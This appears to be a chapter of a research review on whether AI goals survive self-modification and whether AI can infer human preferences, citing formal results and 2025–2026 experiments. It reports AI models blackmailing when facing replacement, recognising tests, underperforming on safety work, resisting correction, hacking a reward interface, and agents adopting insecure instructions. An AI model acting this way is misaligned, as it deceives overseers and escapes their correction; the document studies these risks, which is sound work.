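In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) built a training method with some of the same features. A language model generated moral dilemmas, wrote the marking schemes, graded its own answers and learned from the best ones. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether anyone had authorised an action. Zhang and colleagues guided the model with a document adapted partly from Claude's constitution.

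They then used tests that the model hadn't written. In one, an AI that handles email learns that it faces replacement and has a chance to act unethically, such as by blackmail. The model acted unethically in 79.1 per cent of cases before the training and 3.8 per cent after it. In another, its average score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8. But the score rose to 26.7 in a version of the training that rewarded the model only by its own judgement of whether its answers fitted the document. A model can therefore greatly improve its own conduct, but people need outside tests to find out whether it has.

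Outside tests are less informative if the AI can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, records more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI has a serious fault, which would show in one of every ten tests that the AI mistook for real situations. If it never recognises a test, 100 clean results reduce the chance of a fault to about three in a million. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the same results reduce the chance only to about 4 per cent. If it recognises every test and behaves well, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many tests it passes.

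Developers can make tests more realistic or watch how an AI behaves in ordinary work, but the AI may still not do its best. For example, it might do weaker work on safety research than on other research without saying so. Developers who rely on an AI to help determine whether AI is trustworthy therefore need a way to check its work.

Even good evidence about an AI's behaviour would cover only a limited period and range of situations. Nayebi's proof rules out a general test of whether an arbitrary AI will ever misbehave, but allows one that covers a fixed number of steps. This is a reason to extend an AI's independence for particular kinds of work, while keeping the power to withdraw it, rather than release the AI from correction in a single decision. If an AI's goals can shift when it modifies itself, people would also have to repeat the tests after each important change.

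## Whether goals survive self-modification

Test results can justify giving an AI more independence only if the qualities tested will persist after the AI rewrites itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that a capable AI would keep its Friendliness through any number of rewrites, and would restore it if something removed it. The evidence on this comes from mathematical arguments about idealised agents and from recent experiments with language models. These concern rather different kinds of self-modification, so findings about one don't settle the question for the other.

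### Features an AI would reinvent

Yudkowsky's model for goals that survive self-modification was a fast sorting method. It doesn't matter that a programmer thought of the method first. If someone replaces it with a slower one, the AI will switch back when it notices. If someone also erases the AI's memory of the fast method, the AI will look for the fastest one it can devise and so reinvent it.

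Yudkowsky called such features self-produced and concluded that "Any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable." The AI can reinvent more as it becomes more intelligent, so programmers may add a feature before the AI can justify it, as long as the AI will be able to do so later. A subgoal that depends on a false belief will not last. Programmers who patch a fault in the AI's goals need a real explanation that would have the same effect as the patch, and the AI has to be able to understand that explanation by the time it notices the patch.

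People can rationalise almost anything, so a plausible explanation isn't enough. Yudkowsky suggested that a programmer imagine she could only get a Friendly AI by turning herself into one, and ask whether she would still make the change.

A sorting method is only a subgoal, so the AI can judge it by how well it serves another goal. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be just as hard to dislodge. Under causal validity semantics, the AI would use its whole goal system to evaluate each part, and a sound goal system would pass its own evaluation. He admitted this was circular, but thought an AI with a core wish to be Friendly could correct any number of more superficial errors.

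The comparison with sorting is weakest for the wish to be Friendly. An AI with almost any goal would restore a deleted sorting method because it would want to sort quickly, but only an AI that already wants to be Friendly has a reason to restore Friendliness. Self-production can therefore protect everything except the AI's wish to be Friendly, because it depends on that wish.

Eurisko's rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries passed the program's only test, although Lenat considered it a parasite. A self-modifying system keeps whatever does well by the standard it actually applies, which may differ from the one its designer had in mind. External reference semantics would give an AI a reason to discard such a rule, but only if the AI applied that standard when deciding what to keep.

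### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, whether or not they were good. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also work towards it. For example, if an AI that loves books let an arsonist change it to enjoy burning them, it would later destroy the things it now wants to preserve, so by its present standard the change would be a disaster.

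Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its goal that it never expected to need, and an agent in a conflict might make itself actually want revenge so that others would believe its threats. These exceptions seem narrow, but the second could matter among competing AIs.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their main example, a general-purpose AI plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its goal with one that any outcome satisfies perfectly.

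Suppose the AI expects to play ten more games and win six, with a reward of 1 for each win. If it replaced its goal, it would have no reason to play well, and suppose it would then win none. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the two futures:

| How the AI judges the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
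| By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, predicting how it would really play | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues distinguished hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. They proved that a hedonistic agent always does best by its own measure if it gives itself a goal that every outcome satisfies. It may then act only to survive and keep receiving perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent has no incentive to modify itself, but it might damage itself by accident because it doesn't foresee that changing its program will change its behavior.

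For the realistic agent, they proved that every later version will choose as well, by the original goal, as the first version would have. If the present version chooses perfectly, it will not pick a successor that would do worse in any situation it might really meet, because that would lower the value it expects now. The successor therefore also chooses perfectly, and so does every version after it. The agent needs no rule against modifying itself, and it can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its calculations.

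This theorem is the best formal support for Yudkowsky's claim that a Friendly AI would not want to corrupt its goals. It rests on the demanding assumptions that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do and never chooses wrongly. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess AI would leave its goal alone, but it might still hack the chess program to report a win after every game.

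A realistic agent might remove habits that its designers wanted. Some learning systems occasionally try an action that doesn't look best, in case their beliefs about the world are wrong. Trying such actions usually lowers the reward an agent expects, so it may rewrite itself to stop trying them. It would then keep its goal but lose one way of discovering its mistakes.

### How small errors can grow

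No real agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied an agent that comes close, whose choices at the start lose no more than a small amount, ε, of the total value it could have expected. They found that self-modification can turn this small loss into a complete one.

The trouble comes from discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the beginning. An agent whose choices may cost up to ε by its initial reckoning could therefore accept successors that lose as much as

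ε / γ^(t−1)

at step t, until there is nothing more to lose. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can earn at most 1 per step, so the most it can ever look forward to is 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss reaches about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66. An otherwise similar agent that can't modify itself stays within 0.01 of the best it could do.

An AI that gives little weight to the distant future might replace itself with a program that works very well for five years and then causes harm. The original AI would consider this only a tiny mistake.

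A slightly wrong goal doesn't have this effect. If an agent chooses perfectly but misjudges each reward by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 of the possible 10, however often it rewrites itself. If instead its predictions are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These losses are larger than the first agent's initial error, but they don't grow, because an agent that chooses perfectly never picks a successor that looks worse according to its nearly correct goal or beliefs.

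These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues did not show that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly, and they allowed their agent to make any change to itself at any time. The growth also depends on discounting. Someone who really did care less about the future would have no reason to object to the result, but designers often discount only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. An agent aware of its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, though its reasoning about whether to do so would contain errors too.

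Nobody can correct the agent in this model, and Tětek and colleagues saw their result as a reason for more research on corrigibility. With the figures above, people who examined the agent every 22 steps and restored a sound version could keep the possible loss near 0.1. They would need to recognise a sound version, but could compare it with the original. The result therefore fits Yudkowsky's controlled ascent better than his hope that a mature AI would not need checking.

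### Why an agent can't fully trust a copy of its own reasoning

An agent could avoid such errors by making only changes it had proved safe. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a hypothetical AI of roughly this kind, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. But an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

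Suppose an AI called A reasons in a formal system T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving conclusions from them. A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster AI, B, which uses T and follows the same rule. A can't check B's future actions individually, because B will face situations that A hasn't foreseen. So A reasons in general terms:

1. B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
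2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. B's actions will therefore be safe.

A has to prove the second step of this reasoning within T, and it can't do so unless T is inconsistent. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: for a claim C, T can prove "if T proves C, then C is true" only when T can already prove C.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. In any system that can do enough arithmetic, logicians can construct a sentence, here called L, that amounts to "if T proves L, then C is true". The argument then runs as follows:

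1. Suppose T proves L. Then it proves what L states, that if T proves L, C is true.
2. T can also verify its own proofs, so it proves that T proves L.
3. Putting these together, T proves C. So if T proves L, it also proves C, and T can follow this reasoning for itself.
4. Now add the assumption that T can prove "if T proves C, then C is true". With the previous step, T can prove "if T proves L, then C is true".
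5. That sentence is L. T has therefore proved L, and so it proves C.

This holds for any C, so if A could trust T about every claim, T would prove every claim, including that 0 equals 1 and that a disastrous action is safe. Its proofs would then give its user no guidance.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the consequences for self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors like itself indefinitely, as identical tiles can cover a floor. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their result as a problem for a chain of agents in which each must prove that the next one's logic is consistent, since an inconsistent logic could justify any action. An agent can prove this only if the next one's logic is weaker than its own.

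A could, for instance, use T with an extra axiom stating that T is sound. It could then approve B, which uses plain T, but B could not approve another AI that uses plain T. If A started with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, it could begin a chain of ten successors, each with one axiom fewer than the last. The tenth would have none left and could approve only an AI with a weaker logic. A self-improving AI is supposed to become better at reasoning, but each successor in this chain would use a weaker logic than the one before it.

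*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that A can't affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it uses before the change, so the obstacle doesn't depend on B being a different machine. It is much easier for A to approve one particular action that B has proved safe than to vouch in advance for every judgement B might make. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act independently, which could mean restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. Goertzel's GOLEM also relied on fixed parts.

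Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described endless chains of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. The constructions work in theory but rely on rather artificial systems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used to model agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem by changing the rules for knowledge and belief.

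An agent that works with probabilities may not need a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, although Armstrong didn't show that they would tile. Demski sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose by expected value. Such an agent can accept a successor it considers very likely to be sound, much as a person relies on her own reasoning without having proved that it never fails.

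A small risk of error in each rewrite can add up. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting an AI's goals, and nothing ever repairs the damage, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If the risk is one in 10,000, they have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites, but about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Real errors would probably not be independent, and a later version might repair some of them. Even so, an AI that rewrites itself very often needs a very low error rate, or someone to catch the errors.

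The Löbian obstacle limits how far an AI can guarantee to itself, and therefore to people, that its goals will survive self-modification. It does not prove that goals drift, since an AI could keep its goals perfectly through a million rewrites without being able to prove beforehand that it would.

### How far AI already helps to build AI

Present AI systems don't rewrite themselves in the way these theories describe. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating process in which a language model collects or writes training examples, selects the best ones and trains on them. The model may also improve its answers by criticising and revising them, while automated tests measure its progress. Yang and colleagues call this self-improvement only if it runs without people continually labelling or correcting the results. The process can still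 use other programs, including a second model as teacher or judge.

Models also contribute to the ordinary work of developing their successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). AI had some part in more than 90 per cent of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic based the 26 per cent estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

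METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether help from AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

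METR estimated the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Still, AI's contribution is already large enough for one model's faults to affect the next.

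Anthropic discussed this danger in the essay *When AI builds itself*. In the essay's most extreme scenario, AI systems build their own successors at a pace limited only by the supply of computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic warned that occasional faults in a model's goals might build up over the generations, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people could no longer control the systems.

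The theorem about realistic agents offers limited reassurance here because it concerns an agent that chooses its successor by its present goals, whereas training can change a model's behaviour without the model choosing anything. Researchers have found some models behaving strategically during training in ways that could protect their existing dispositions. But people and automated procedures still largely determine what training does, and a model that wanted to keep its goals might fail.

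### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six large language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, and tried it out in test conversations. It could then adopt the draft or declare that no further change would help. Whenever it adopted a draft, it explained what it had changed and why in a message to the next version.

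Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three sets of directions, for 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations in all. Stroganov gave the models no goal in one set, told them to make themselves happier in another, and told them in the third to make themselves better and to decide what "better" meant. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on its instructions. Two versions of Claude declared themselves finished in every run. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rounds, saying it would be "dishonest" to make more changes without evidence of a problem. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stopped in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model was still adding material such as procedures for calming a crisis.

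Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values of all six models. These values remained through repeated rewriting, even in the run of 101 versions, though their wording changed a good deal. This looks rather like Yudkowsky's self-production, since the prompts started out blank and each model repeatedly filled them with similar values.

But the experiment did not change the most likely source of those values, the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that largely determine how it behaves. The same trained model wrote every version of a prompt. If its training inclined it to write about honesty, it would probably do so in the hundredth version as well as the first. A closer test of Yudkowsky's claim would be to alter the weights and check whether the model restored its original values.

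Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts but not the models' behavior. A model could recommend honesty in a hundred successive prompts and still answer questions less honestly under the last one than under the first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some models keep describing their values in similar terms, but weak evidence that they would keep acting on those values.

### Measuring drift in answers

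In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked at a model's output instead of its instructions. They ran Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, through up to 20 cycles of improvement on each of 189 tasks. The tasks were split equally between writing code, solving school-level mathematics problems, and answering questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions.

After each cycle, a "Goal Drift Index" measured how far the output had moved. The index was weighted 38 per cent for changes in meaning, 29 per cent for statistical patterns, 21 per cent for structure and 12 per cent for vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues set these weights and a danger level of 0.44 from a trial with 18 tasks. They also checked for specific faults, such as made-up facts and forbidden code, and stopped the process if it crossed a limit.

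| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift rose in the first few cycles and then levelled off, staying below the danger level for every type of task. The trend was flat or downward on 121 tasks, but drift kept increasing on the other 68. Sahoo and colleagues advised developers to consider stopping after five to seven cycles, because most of the benefit came early.

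Despite its name, the index measures how much the output has changed, not whether the goal has. An answer has to change to improve, and a model could adopt a worse aim while writing in much the same way. The 170 violations are more informative. All of them occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. Code either runs or fails, so the process could distinguish real improvements from apparent ones. It had no such clear signal for truth, where a more fluent answer may only be a more convincing mistake. Most of what people mean by Friendliness is even harder to check than truth.

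### Changes that outlast their causes

More worrying results come from agents that learn from their own experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself "misevolution". They studied agents that retrained their models, stored memories, made or collected tools, and reorganised their workflows, and they found problems with each kind of change, even in agents built on leading models. One coding agent refused about 99 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only about 54 per cent after it had built up a memory of its earlier work, even though nobody had retrained its underlying model.

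A customer-service agent could go wrong in a similar way. If it remembers that customers gave high ratings after receiving refunds, it may start to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Its designers wanted satisfied customers and a solvent company, but its memories recorded only the ratings. This is close to what happened in Eurisko, where raising the score no longer served Lenat's purpose.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno followed such a change through several generations. They used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can rewrite both its own method of making improvements and a second agent that does the tasks. They planted tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates. A certificate normally lets a program check that it has reached the genuine site,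 but no outside authority vouches for a self-signed one. The first agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip the check.

Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they hadn't seen before. They continued to do so even after the system was further improved on a clean set of tasks. Yudkowsky had expected a self-modifying AI to discard any feature that its goals gave it no reason to keep. Here a harmful feature outlasted the tasks that had produced it, perhaps because the clean tasks never penalised it. His claim was about mature AIs that understand their own design, so the experiment doesn't refute it, but people can't yet rely on AI systems to remove their own harmful features.

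Inspecting the training data may not reveal every trait a model inherits from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned owls.

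Harmful tendencies could pass from one model to another in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, as models from different families do. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training one on the other's output will move it towards the other, whatever the output is about. A reader would find no signs of owls in the numbers, because the pattern affects only closely related models.

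When a developer uses one model to produce training material for the next, good dispositions might pass down without anyone having to describe them. But faults could pass down too, and filtering the material for objectionable content wouldn't remove them. Developers would have to test the new model's behaviour and know which models had contributed to its training.

Pu and colleagues found more research on whether self-improving systems become more capable than on whether they also stay safe and correctable. Even ordinary training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety, and there is little evidence on how well repairs last in later versions. They recommend following systems over many updates. To judge a new improvement method, researchers would run it and the old method from the same version of the system, with the same resources. Independent tests matter because a system that revises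 its own tests can raise its scores without getting better.

These experiments mostly last for tens of updates, and the models in them understand little of their own workings. They show that harmful drift happens in systems now in use or close to it, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often it would happen in a more capable AI. A better understanding of its own workings might help such an AI find and repair unwanted changes, but only if it still cared about the standard those changes violated.

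### Keeping a goal and having the right one

Everitt and colleagues remarked that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original goal is bad. Their realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake for the same reason that it would refuse to corrupt itself. Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of starting with the right goal and a 95 per cent chance of keeping whatever goal it starts with. It then has a 57 per cent chance of starting with the right goal and keeping it, and a 38 per cent chance of starting with a wrong goal and keeping that. Making the goal more stable raises both figures.

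Drift and error therefore need different remedies. People can look for drift by comparing a new version with an old one, but this won't reveal a mistake that both versions share. To find that, they have to compare the AI's goal with what they originally wanted. Corrigibility helps with both problems, as long as it passes to the AI's successors.

Yudkowsky's design makes the distinction harder to apply, because his AI is supposed to change its description of Friendliness as it learns. Everitt and colleagues noted a danger in designs where learning changes the goal itself. A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that no longer learns. External reference semantics avoids this by keeping the aim fixed on actual Friendliness while the description improves. Each rewrite must preserve the AI's commitment to actual Friendliness and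 a sound way of learning about it.

An observer, however, sees mainly the description and the behaviour that follows from it. Suppose an AI starts out trying to fulfil people's requests. After some study, it decides to fulfil the requests they would make if they knew the facts. Later it decides to give them what a wiser version of themselves would want, and eventually it stops asking them. Each revision could be a discovery about Friendliness or a step away from it. A record of the changes would show when each one happened, but someone would have to know what the people who first taught the AI had meant to tell which changes were mistakes.

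## Whether an AI can learn what people meant

In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, an AI is meant to keep its programmers' valid reasons and correct their mistakes, but it never observes either directly. It has to infer from what a programmer says and does how much comes from what she wants and how much from errors in how she pursues it. If it can't tell the two apart, it may mistake something she wants for an error and correct it.

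### Three explanations of the same conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behavior alone can never establish what she wants. They describe a person by a goal, which scores her options, and a planner, which contains all her good reasoning and biases. The planner turns the goal into action, and an observer sees only the action.

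Suppose a programmer always tells a traffic AI to keep cars on the right. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of right | Value of left | How she chooses | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value | "Right" |
| She is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value | "Right" |
| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Says "right" by rote | "Right" |

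An AI that accepts the first explanation will keep cars on the right, while one that accepts the second will move them all to the left, believing that is what she really wants. Observing her more doesn't help, because all three explanations predict every word she says. Any goal will fit her words if the AI assumes a strange enough planner.

An AI that knew nothing about her planner could only hedge between the two sides. If the side she wants is worth 1 and the other side −1, a wrong choice loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever side she wants, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that this holds generally. Whatever policy the AI follows, some goal that fits the person's behavior would make its average loss at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

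The proof assumes the AI can already predict everything the person would do, so it applies even to an AI past the Bayesian Boundary.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The anti-rational and rote explanations sound absurd, and learning programs usually filter out absurd explanations by selecting simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express an explanation. Each explanation consists of a goal and a planner, and running the planner on the goal reproduces the person's behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than a bare description of what she does. The rote explanation and the explanation that whatever she does is exactly what she wants each add only a line or two of code to that description, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be.

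Putting a minus sign in front of both her real goal and her real planner, with all its biases, turns the true explanation into a false one that also fits her conduct. The signs cancel, so the predicted conduct is the same. The program is barely longer, but its goal is the opposite of hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect, but did not prove, that the true explanation of a person's behavior is more complex than the absurd ones. The true explanation has to include exactly how people go wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person would include a great many such details. Suppose an AI halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit of program length. If the true explanation is 20 bits longer than an absurd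 one, the AI will start by rating it about a million times less likely, and no observation will change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

The argument depends somewhat on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is one character long, but she would have to know that explanation first.

### What becomes of the 2001 correction

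The theorem poses a problem for Yudkowsky's method of correcting a programmer's factual errors. Suppose she says that cars should keep right because it is safer, but the evidence shows that the left is safer. The AI can check the facts about safety, but it can't tell from her conduct whether safety was her real reason. If she wants fewer accidents, cars should keep left. If she is attached to keeping right as her people's custom, and mentions safety because it sounds more respectable, switching to the left would sacrifice what she cared about. An AI that reasons about shapers, the causes behind moral judgements, still has to decide which of them influenced her judgement.

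Economists have the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns. If a person faces ten situations with two options in each, her choices provide 10 numbers, but it takes 211 to describe her patience, her preferences and her beliefs about what each option leads to. Researchers narrow the gap by making further assumptions, such as that her beliefs match the real probabilities. An AI can't make that assumption if it is looking for its programmers' false beliefs.

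Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task is hopeless. The theorem applies to people too, yet people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an AI needs some as well.

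Yudkowsky already expected the AI to take its first idea of a good reason from its programmers, so this damages the 2001 plan less than it first appears to. But an error in that idea would be unusually hard to find, because an AI with a wrong normative assumption could predict its programmers' behaviour perfectly for ever, whereas a false belief about traffic will probably lead to a wrong prediction eventually.

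### Asking people for their reasons

The obvious remedy is for the AI to ask the programmer why she wants cars on the right. Strictly speaking, her answer is only more behavior for the AI to interpret, and an anti-rational person would presumably give misleading answers. But in practice, asking should help a good deal if the AI makes the fairly mild normative assumption that people usually know their own reasons and report them honestly.

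A programmer's account of her reasons is not always true, and it may depend on when and how the AI asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. In another experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds. People are also partly blind to their own biases.

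The AI might instead look at how she reaches her decisions. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but an observer who could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which goal she had.

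To do that with a human Alice, the observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards. Yudkowsky's anchors point to whatever was going on in a programmer's mind, so an AI that followed them by scanning the programmer's brain would face the same difficulty.

### Building in a theory of human error

Most researchers have tried to supply the missing assumptions as a theory of how people go wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes work that adds details to the theory by hand from work that learns the theory from data. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical name for inferring goals from behaviour.)

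Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added two kinds of error by hand: false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation by reducing a reward's value the longer it is delayed. In the simplest version, the AI divides the reward by one plus the delay in days. Then $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so she takes the $100.

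In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A program that treats all mistakes as random would probably conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Their program also considers the possibility that she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. If someone takes a longer route that avoids the shop, the program can infer that this person foresaw the temptation. It can also infer that the woman was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed.

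They then showed the program three trips, two that ended at the doughnut shop and one that ended at the café. It gave a 59 per cent chance that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought the person preferred it. The human figure is close enough to an even split that chance could explain it. The comparison also tests only whether the program shares people's normative assumptions, not whether those assumptions are right.

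An AI that assumes people make the wrong kind of error can misread what they want more badly than one that assumes they make none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. An AI that knew only about errors caused by temptation might decide that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she can do it again.

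Shah and colleagues therefore had an AI learn what kinds of mistakes people make. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids with good and bad squares, and measured how well someone could do by pursuing the goals the AI inferred. They assumed that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes in similar tasks. An anti-rational person could also satisfy that assumption, so they needed a second one. Either the AI first saw some tasks in which it knew the person's goal, or it started by assuming that the person was nearly rational.

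| What the AI assumed about the person | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | 67.0% |
| She makes random mistakes | 79.7% |
| It can learn her mistakes from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| It can learn her mistakes, starting from the idea that she is nearly rational | 86.4% |
| It can learn her mistakes with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row looks very much like what the impossibility theorem predicts. With no idea of what sensible behaviour is, the AI learned almost nothing useful from 8,000 examples. The middle rows are encouraging, but the learning methods lost some reward because they had to use an approximate model of planning. When the simulated person made no mistakes, an exact model achieved 98.1 per cent of the possible reward and the learning methods achieved about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, and they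 tested the methods only on simulated people.

A person's mistakes can even help an AI learn what she wants, if it understands them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards above and below it. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward she wanted, so her caution wouldn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better, so the AI can learn which one that is.

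People may also still be learning what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the AI assumes only that her choices become nearly as good as possible over time, it can learn her favourite by copying her latest choice. But they proved that no method is then guaranteed to recover the rest of her preferences, such as how much she would mind watching a comedy instead. To learn more, the AI needs a stronger assumption, for example that she picks options more often the more she likes them. So once its programmers have gone, an AI may know their best choice in every familiar situation and still not know which of the remaining options they would prefer when that choice is unavailable.

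### When the theory is slightly wrong

No theory of human error will be exactly right. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), even a small inaccuracy can do a great deal of damage.

Suppose a woman values a reward one step away at 0.90 of the same reward now. Someone offers her a job that costs her 900 now and pays 1,000 at the next step. After discounting, the cost and the pay cancel, and she turns the job down because of an inconvenience worth 1. An AI that puts her discount at 0.91 instead of 0.90 thinks the job was worth 10 to her before the inconvenience. It concludes that the inconvenience bothers her at least ten times as much as it does. With larger sums, the same error would produce a larger misunderstanding.

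Skalse and Abate proved that for the standard models of behaviour, any error about a person's discount rate or how she thinks the world works, however small, can lead the AI to a goal almost unrelated to her true one. An error about how randomly she acts does not have this effect. They also found that two very different goals can produce almost identical behaviour, so a slight misreading of what someone does can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what she wants.

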